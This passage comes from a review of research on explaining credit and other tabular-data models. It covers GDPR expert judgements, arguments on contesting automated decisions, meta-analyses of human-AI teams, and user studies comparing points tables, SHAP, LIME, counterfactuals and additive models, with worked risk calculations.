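Legal experts have doubts about these displays too. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, to act as a bank's legal consultant and judge explanations of refused loans. The nine people who completed the questionnaire each saw a SHAP plot for the whole model and two of three kinds of explanation for single applicants: SHAP plots, decision rules, or examples of changed applications that the bank would have accepted. Eight saw the single-applicant SHAP plots. The researchers also held six interviews.

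The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and State and colleagues could not identify any one method as complying with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help customers use their rights. Their answers were similar for customers the model had refused correctly and those it had refused by mistake. Because the participants were few and chosen for their expertise, the study is more useful for identifying objections than for showing how common they are.

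### Can an attribution show that a decision was wrong?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision, and researchers often present explanations as a way to make this right usable. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far this holds for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the application that would have reversed the decision.

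Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that standard explanations don't give an applicant sufficient grounds to overturn a decision. They distinguish two ways a loan refusal can be wrong: the applicant would have repaid the loan, or the true risk for people with the same recorded features is below the lender's cut-off. They prove that an explanation combined with common sense does not establish either kind of error.

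Their argument about LIME starts from a rule that most people would accept, such as that a higher income shouldn't raise the risk of default. Suppose LIME gives income a coefficient of +0.05, so that earning one standard deviation more would raise the predicted probability by 5 points. This conflicts with the rule, but LIME's linear fit might be inaccurate. The theorem therefore requires the fit to be close enough:

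mean squared error of the fit < variance of (coefficient × income) over LIME's artificial cases

If income has a standard deviation of 0.5 among these cases, the right-hand side is (0.05 × 0.5)² = 0.000625, or a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. If LIME varied the features independently and its error is smaller than that, the model must break the rule somewhere near the applicant. If the rule is correct, the model must then give someone there a wrong probability.

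But that person may not be the applicant, and the error may be too small to matter. If the model puts the applicant's risk at 82% when the true figure is 80%, it is inaccurate, but the lender would refuse the loan either way. Counterfactuals and anchors can support a slightly stronger conclusion, that some similar applicant got the wrong decision, though not necessarily this one. Freiesleben and colleagues are even more doubtful about a counterfactual form of Shapley values, which depends on predictions for cases far from the applicant and so can't reliably reveal a nearby error.

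They propose three better kinds of evidence. One is disagreement between models that the lender could equally well have used. If p is the share of these models that would refuse the applicant, the chance that a randomly chosen one makes the wrong decision is at least:

min(p, 1 − p)

For example, if 70 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 accept, either the 70 or the 30 are wrong, so the chance of a wrong decision is at least 30%. This would be a serious objection to an automatic refusal, although it doesn't show which group is right. The applicant can't calculate this figure from a SHAP chart of the single model the lender chose.

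A mistake in the applicant's record is another kind of evidence. In the original credit model, the applicant's debt of 1.5 contributes to a predicted risk of 82%. If the true debt is −0.5, the log-odds fall from 1.5 to −0.1 and the risk falls to about 48%, so a lender with a cut-off of 50% should accept the application. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that lenders show applicants their data and let them test corrected values. An attribution can't show that an entry is wrong, but it can show which entries are most worth checking, as the factor lists did for the incorrect debt-collection account.

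The third kind is information the model never had, such as proof that a bank's error caused the late payments. This may be the strongest ground for reversing a refusal, but it has to come from the applicant.

### Meta-analyses and when explanations help

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also find little average benefit. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference. The combination did best relative to its members when people alone were better than the AI at the task.

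An earlier analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found that people who saw predictions with explanations did better than people without any AI, but no better than people who saw the predictions alone. Both analyses combine results for tables, images and text, and an average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions, such as the gain from SHAP on German credit and the loss from factor lists when a model did not use someone's income.

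Explanations have helped most clearly when people were asked about the model itself. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, LIME helped people predict the outputs of a census model, and in the UK study, lists of factors helped people identify what an applicant should change. An explanation contains much of the answer to such questions. It is harder for an explanation to improve a decision about whether someone will repay a loan, because it usually adds no new facts about the borrower.

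An explanation can still help someone who has information the model lacks. Suppose a loan officer learns that the applicant's two late payments were a bank's error. In the original credit model, SHAP gives late payments a contribution of 1.0. The officer can subtract this from the log-odds of 1.5, which lowers the predicted risk from 82% to 62%. The model would also output 62% if late payments were set to the average. Without the explanation, the officer would know that 82% was too high but not by how much.

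This calculation fails when features interact. In the version of the model where debt increases the effect of late payments, the log-odds are 2.7 and late payments have a SHAP value of 1.6. Subtracting that value gives a risk of 75%, but the model still predicts 62% without the late payments, because removing them also removes the whole interaction, half of which SHAP had assigned to debt. To find the risk without the late payments, the officer would do better to enter the corrected value and run the model again.

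## User studies that compare built-in and post-hoc explanations

One argument for replacing black boxes with readable models is that people understand readable models better than black boxes with post-hoc explanations. Few experiments have compared the two directly, and most of those also changed something else, most often how much of the model people could see.

### One refused loan and four displays

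The most direct comparison is *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021), in which 400 adults from a French consumer panel imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. The algorithm used six facts: the amount, the duration, the repayments as a share of income, years in work, property, and earlier loans from the same bank.

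John-Mathews trained two models on the German credit data, a logistic regression with whole-number coefficients and a small neural network. Both had an AUROC of about 0.8. The participants fell into four groups of 100:

- The first group got no explanation.
- The second saw the logistic regression as a points table. Each answer earned points, and the bank accepted totals above 210. The applicant had 43 + 9 + 36 + 42 + 38 + 33 = 201.
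- The third saw a bar chart of Shapley values for the neural network's decision.
- The fourth saw two counterfactuals for the network, one giving a loan amount that it would have accepted and the other a duration.

The groups judged different models, which could have affected the results. To limit this effect, John-Mathews chose an applicant for whom the two models had the same post-hoc explanation.

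Participants first rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 and then took a test. The test had two questions on whether a fact had counted for or against the applicant, two on how to change the application, and two on how other changes would affect the result. Participants could score from 0 to 2 on each pair.

| Measure | No explanation | Points table | Shapley chart | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
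| Understanding, test score | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Understanding, own rating | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Knowing what to change, test score | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Knowing what to change, own rating | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Predicting other cases, test score | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Predicting other cases, own rating | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |

People who saw the Shapley chart felt better able to change their application than people with no explanation, but they scored about the same. People who saw counterfactuals felt better able to predict other cases than people with no explanation, but they did worse. The points table was the only display that clearly improved all three test scores. John-Mathews concludes that post-hoc explanations give people a false sense of understanding, and that organisations should prefer simple or additive models where they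 can.

The Shapley chart scored highest for understanding, but its lead over the points table is uncertain. If each person's two answers were independent, a gap of 0.16 would have a p-value of about 0.07.

### Seeing one case or the whole model

The scores look less surprising given which answers each display contained. In the Shapley chart, the colour of a bar shows whether a fact counted for or against the applicant, so people only had to read the chart to answer questions about this. In the points table, every entry is zero or more, so people had to compare the applicant's entry with the alternatives. For example, five years in work earned 42 points, the most available for that fact.

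For the other four questions, the points table had the advantage. It shows that a loan of €3,500 earns 52 points instead of 43, that a duration of eight months earns 19 instead of 9, and that life insurance earns one point less than a car. The Shapley chart has a single bar for property, which describes the car the applicant owns, so nobody could work out from it what effect life insurance would have.

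Common sense was little help either, since few people would expect a larger loan to improve their chances. This may be why the group with no explanation scored only 0.49 on what to change, when guessing between the two substantive answers would have given 1.0. (By the table's own rule, a loan of €3,500 brings the total to exactly 210, which is still not enough. The question asked only how to improve the chances, so the answer stands.)

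The counterfactuals group got only about half of the same questions right, fewer than the people who had to find the answers in the points table. Missing information can't explain this score, because the group's display showed that the network would have accepted a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, or a duration of under 12 months.

The experiment varied two things at once, because the points table is built-in and covers the whole model, while the Shapley chart is post-hoc and covers one case.

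| | One case | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | The applicant's six scores | The full points table |
| Post-hoc | The Shapley chart | A readable model fitted to the network's outputs |

John-Mathews compared the top right of this grid with the bottom left. Someone who saw only the applicant's six scores would know no more about life insurance than someone who saw the Shapley chart, and might do worse on the questions about understanding. The applicant's highest score, 43, was for the loan amount, but the best possible amount would have scored 9 points more.

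*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) explains a black box by generating new cases, labelling them with the black box's output and fitting a decision tree to them. For a random forest trained on breast-cancer data, the tree matched the forest's labels with an F1 score of 0.957 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms).

Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about extracted models, such as what change would alter a prediction and which patients were at high risk. The extracted trees were at least as easy to use as the alternatives, which included a list of if-then rules fitted to a random forest for diabetes risk. Both the trees and the alternatives were post-hoc, so the study doesn't show how a built-in tree would have performed. But people can read a tree equally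 well whether it is the model or an approximation of it, so a built-in tree would have an advantage only where the approximation and the black box disagree.

Rerunning the method can also change the extracted tree. In pairs of trees extracted from the same diabetes forest, only 67% of the corresponding nodes matched, even when the method used 20,000 generated cases to choose each split.

Showing users more of the model doesn't always help them. Participants in the French test had to say what would happen if the application changed, a task that favours a complete rule. In the UK credit experiment by Belton and colleagues, participants had to judge whether a decision was right, and adding the rule slightly lowered their accuracy.

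### Data scientists using an additive model or SHAP

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) avoided the problem of scope because both of its tools showed the whole model as well as single cases. Data scientists used either an additive model with charts from the InterpretML package or a LightGBM model with charts from the SHAP package. The models had test accuracies of 0.907 and 0.904. The researchers wanted to run both tools on the additive model, but computing its SHAP values took too long.

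They first watched 11 data scientists explore census income data in which they had planted several faults. For instance, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed. One user of the additive model saw the jump and decided that it made sense. Only one person noticed that the same type of government job appeared under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems they were meant to find, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Six people used one tool and five used the other, which was too few to compare the tools.

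A survey of 197 data scientists compared built-in and post-hoc explanations. About half saw normal charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

Users of the additive model answered more questions about the charts correctly than SHAP users did, felt more confident that they understood the charts and reported less mental effort. When shown the rearranged charts, they were also, appropriately, less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were not more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model, or less willing to deploy it. About two-thirds of all participants thought the model was ready.

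These results favour the additive model, but they may reflect the charts more than the explanations. The accuracy questions tested chart reading, for example by asking for the third most important feature. SHAP's chart for a single case crowded all the contributions onto one line, and a participant in the first study asked whether they needed calipers to read it. SHAP values can also be shown in an ordinary bar chart, as they were in the fraud experiments. Three of the researchers had helped create InterpretML, though they registered their planned analyses in advance, which limits the scope for bias.

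Neither tool gave people a good understanding of the numbers. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores in the single-case charts meant, and 54.6% didn't understand them at all. An additive model's terms are exact, but that doesn't help much if people mistake them for predictions, as many participants did.

In a survey for the master's thesis *A Quantitative Comparison of Local Explanation Methods*, de Bondt (2020) showed 14 data professionals explanations from three glass-box models and from XGBoost with SHAP. The survey covered only explanations of single cases. One of the glass-box models, SLIM, makes predictions by adding up small whole numbers.

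| | Logistic regression | SLIM | EBM | XGBoost with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered a true-or-false question correctly | 78% | 64% | 86% | 71% |
| Own rating of understanding (1–7) | 5.21 | 5.79 | 4.64 | 5.43 |
| Number who preferred it | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The EBM had the best test result and the lowest rating for understanding, and no participant preferred it. The test result means little, because the difference between 86% and 71% amounts to two people and de Bondt found that the questions were ambiguous. The preferences are clearer, but they reflect views of the models as much as of the explanations. Participants saw how accurately each model predicted before they chose, and most of those who picked SHAP mentioned XGBoost's predictive power or the convenient software.

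### Learning from examples

Built-in explanations can also use examples instead of numbers. A prototype model classifies a case by its similarity to typical cases it has learned, so those typical cases explain the prediction. Hase and Bansal included one in the experiment in which LIME helped people predict a census model's output. They report that the prototype model helped people predict how a case would be classified after it was changed.

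This result is encouraging for built-in explanations, but the experiment covered text as well as tables, and on the census data alone only LIME had a clear effect. A prototype model is also a different classifier from the one LIME explains, so if people predict it better, that could be because its behaviour is simpler.

In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue that prototypes suit non-experts because people naturally compare a new case with a typical one, whereas a long list of attributions requires slow calculation. They admit that a complete row with hundreds of columns would be as hard to take in as a list of attributions, so they recommend prototypes that cover only a few related features. Nobody has yet made this work well for tables. They cite a user study as evidence that people prefer examples, but it used images, text and audio, so their argument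 still needs to be tested on tabular data.

### Visible and hidden models

Another way to test built-in explanations is to give everyone the same predictions and let only some people see how the model computes them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments of this kind, with 3,800 people in total. The task was regression rather than classification, with participants estimating the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others did not.

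The researchers constrained the two models to give the same predictions for the apartments in the study, and every participant saw all eight features of each apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Those with a model guessed its prediction for each of 12 apartments, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual (one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet), and the model priced them far too high.

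People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. However, they didn't follow its good predictions significantly more closely than people with a black box did. People who could see a model's coefficients were also worse at correcting its large mistakes on the unusual apartments. A second experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the US, had much the same results.

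In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and the researchers measured how far they then moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. Showing people the coefficients did not significantly change this measure, and those who saw them were no longer worse at correcting mistakes.

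Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people had missed the unusual apartments because the coefficients gave them too much to look at. The fourth experiment supported this. Without a warning, people who saw the coefficients were again worse at correcting the model's mistakes, but the difference disappeared when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were also the worst at predicting the model's output, and their own estimates were less accurate.

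These experiments show that an exact, complete explanation can make people worse at catching errors, and that a simple warning can remove the harm. They had no post-hoc arm, so they don't show that SHAP or LIME would have done better. A SHAP chart with eight bars might distract people just as much. The effect may also differ for classifiers, where a person accepts or rejects a decision instead of adjusting a price.

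### Reading too much into an exact explanation

People can also misunderstand an explanation by drawing conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models predicted the risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index.

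The researchers used only glass-box models so that every explanation would be faithful. Any misunderstanding would then come from the reader or the display, not from a poor approximation. Each participant saw four explanations: the model itself, the importance of each feature in the whole model, a map of how one person's prediction changes with two features, and a counterfactual for one person.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only the first statement, so the right answer for the second was "impossible to infer". For example, a feature importance chart shows that the model relies heavily on insulin, but not whether more insulin would raise or lower the predicted risk.

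| Explanation | Covers | Correct on what it shows | Correct on what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | One case | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | Whole model | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | One case | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | Whole model | 50% | About 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical model. With three possible answers, random guessing would be right 33% of the time. For three of the four explanations, people did worse than chance at recognising what they couldn't know. People most often misread the two explanations they found easiest to understand. The percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because each explanation needed its own questions.

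Participants were often confident in conclusions that the explanation didn't support. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 72 for the statements that the explanation settled and 67 for those that it didn't. For feature importance and for the model itself, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were significantly more confident than those who realised that they couldn't.

Participants who saw the model itself, a decision tree, scored lowest on understanding what an explanation shows, even though the tree contains everything the model computes. They also tended to assume that the feature at the top was the most important, which isn't always true. The researchers measured importance by how much a feature's splits help separate the classes in the training data, and a drawing of the tree doesn't show this.

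This result seems to conflict with the French experiment, where people did well with a complete model, but the two studies used different questions and displays. The French participants saw whole-number points with the applicant's total already added up. In the medical study, people who saw the logistic regression got an equation and a table of coefficients. Both displays are exact, but the points table leaves the reader much less to calculate.

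Xuan and colleagues suggest combining explanations that cover each other's gaps, such as showing feature importance next to the map of two features. They didn't test this. The apartment experiments are a reason to check whether the extra information would overload people.

### Designing a cleaner comparison

User studies from 2025 and 2026 that directly compare built-in and post-hoc explanations are hard to find. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested an explanation tool on ten novices and ten experts, but all three of its methods were post-hoc. Rossberg and colleagues compared different SHAP explanations with each other. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared a glass-box model with post-hoc methods in a medical setting, but without human participants. In credit, the 2025 UK experiment took all its displays from one small decision tree. Xuan and colleagues used a medical scenario but tested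 members of the general public rather than doctors.

Xuan and colleagues cite two older experiments with differing results. Cheng and colleagues (2019) found that people understood a university admissions algorithm better when they could see how it worked, although they didn't feel that they did. Bell and colleagues (2022), who studied models for public policy, found that people could consider a black box just as explainable as a linear regression or a decision tree.

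Such studies may be scarce partly because a fair comparison has to control so much. The two models should give the same predictions for the cases in the study. Both explanations should use the same kind of chart and have the same scope, either one case or the whole model. Participants shouldn't know which method they are looking at, since several of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' studies trusted their tool because it was popular or publicly available.

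Once all of this is equal, an additive model's terms and SHAP values look alike. If the models have no interactions, the numbers will also be nearly the same, and even a large study would find no difference. The questions therefore have to cover cases where the two explanations differ in content.

The lender's model with an interaction between debt and late payments is such a case. A researcher could ask participants to estimate the applicant's risk if the late payments were average. The model predicts 62%, but someone who subtracts the SHAP value for late payments gets 75%, as the loan officer did in the earlier example. The EBM's chart has one bar of 1.0 for late payments and another of 1.2 for its interaction with debt, and both fall to zero when late payments are average. Someone who subtracts both from the log-odds of 2.7 gets the correct risk of 62%.

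But a participant who forgot the pair bar would subtract only 1.0 and answer 85%, which is further from the truth than the SHAP reader's answer. The exact explanation is better here only if people know how to use a pair term. Kaur and colleagues and de Bondt both used additive models without pair terms, so neither study tested whether people do.
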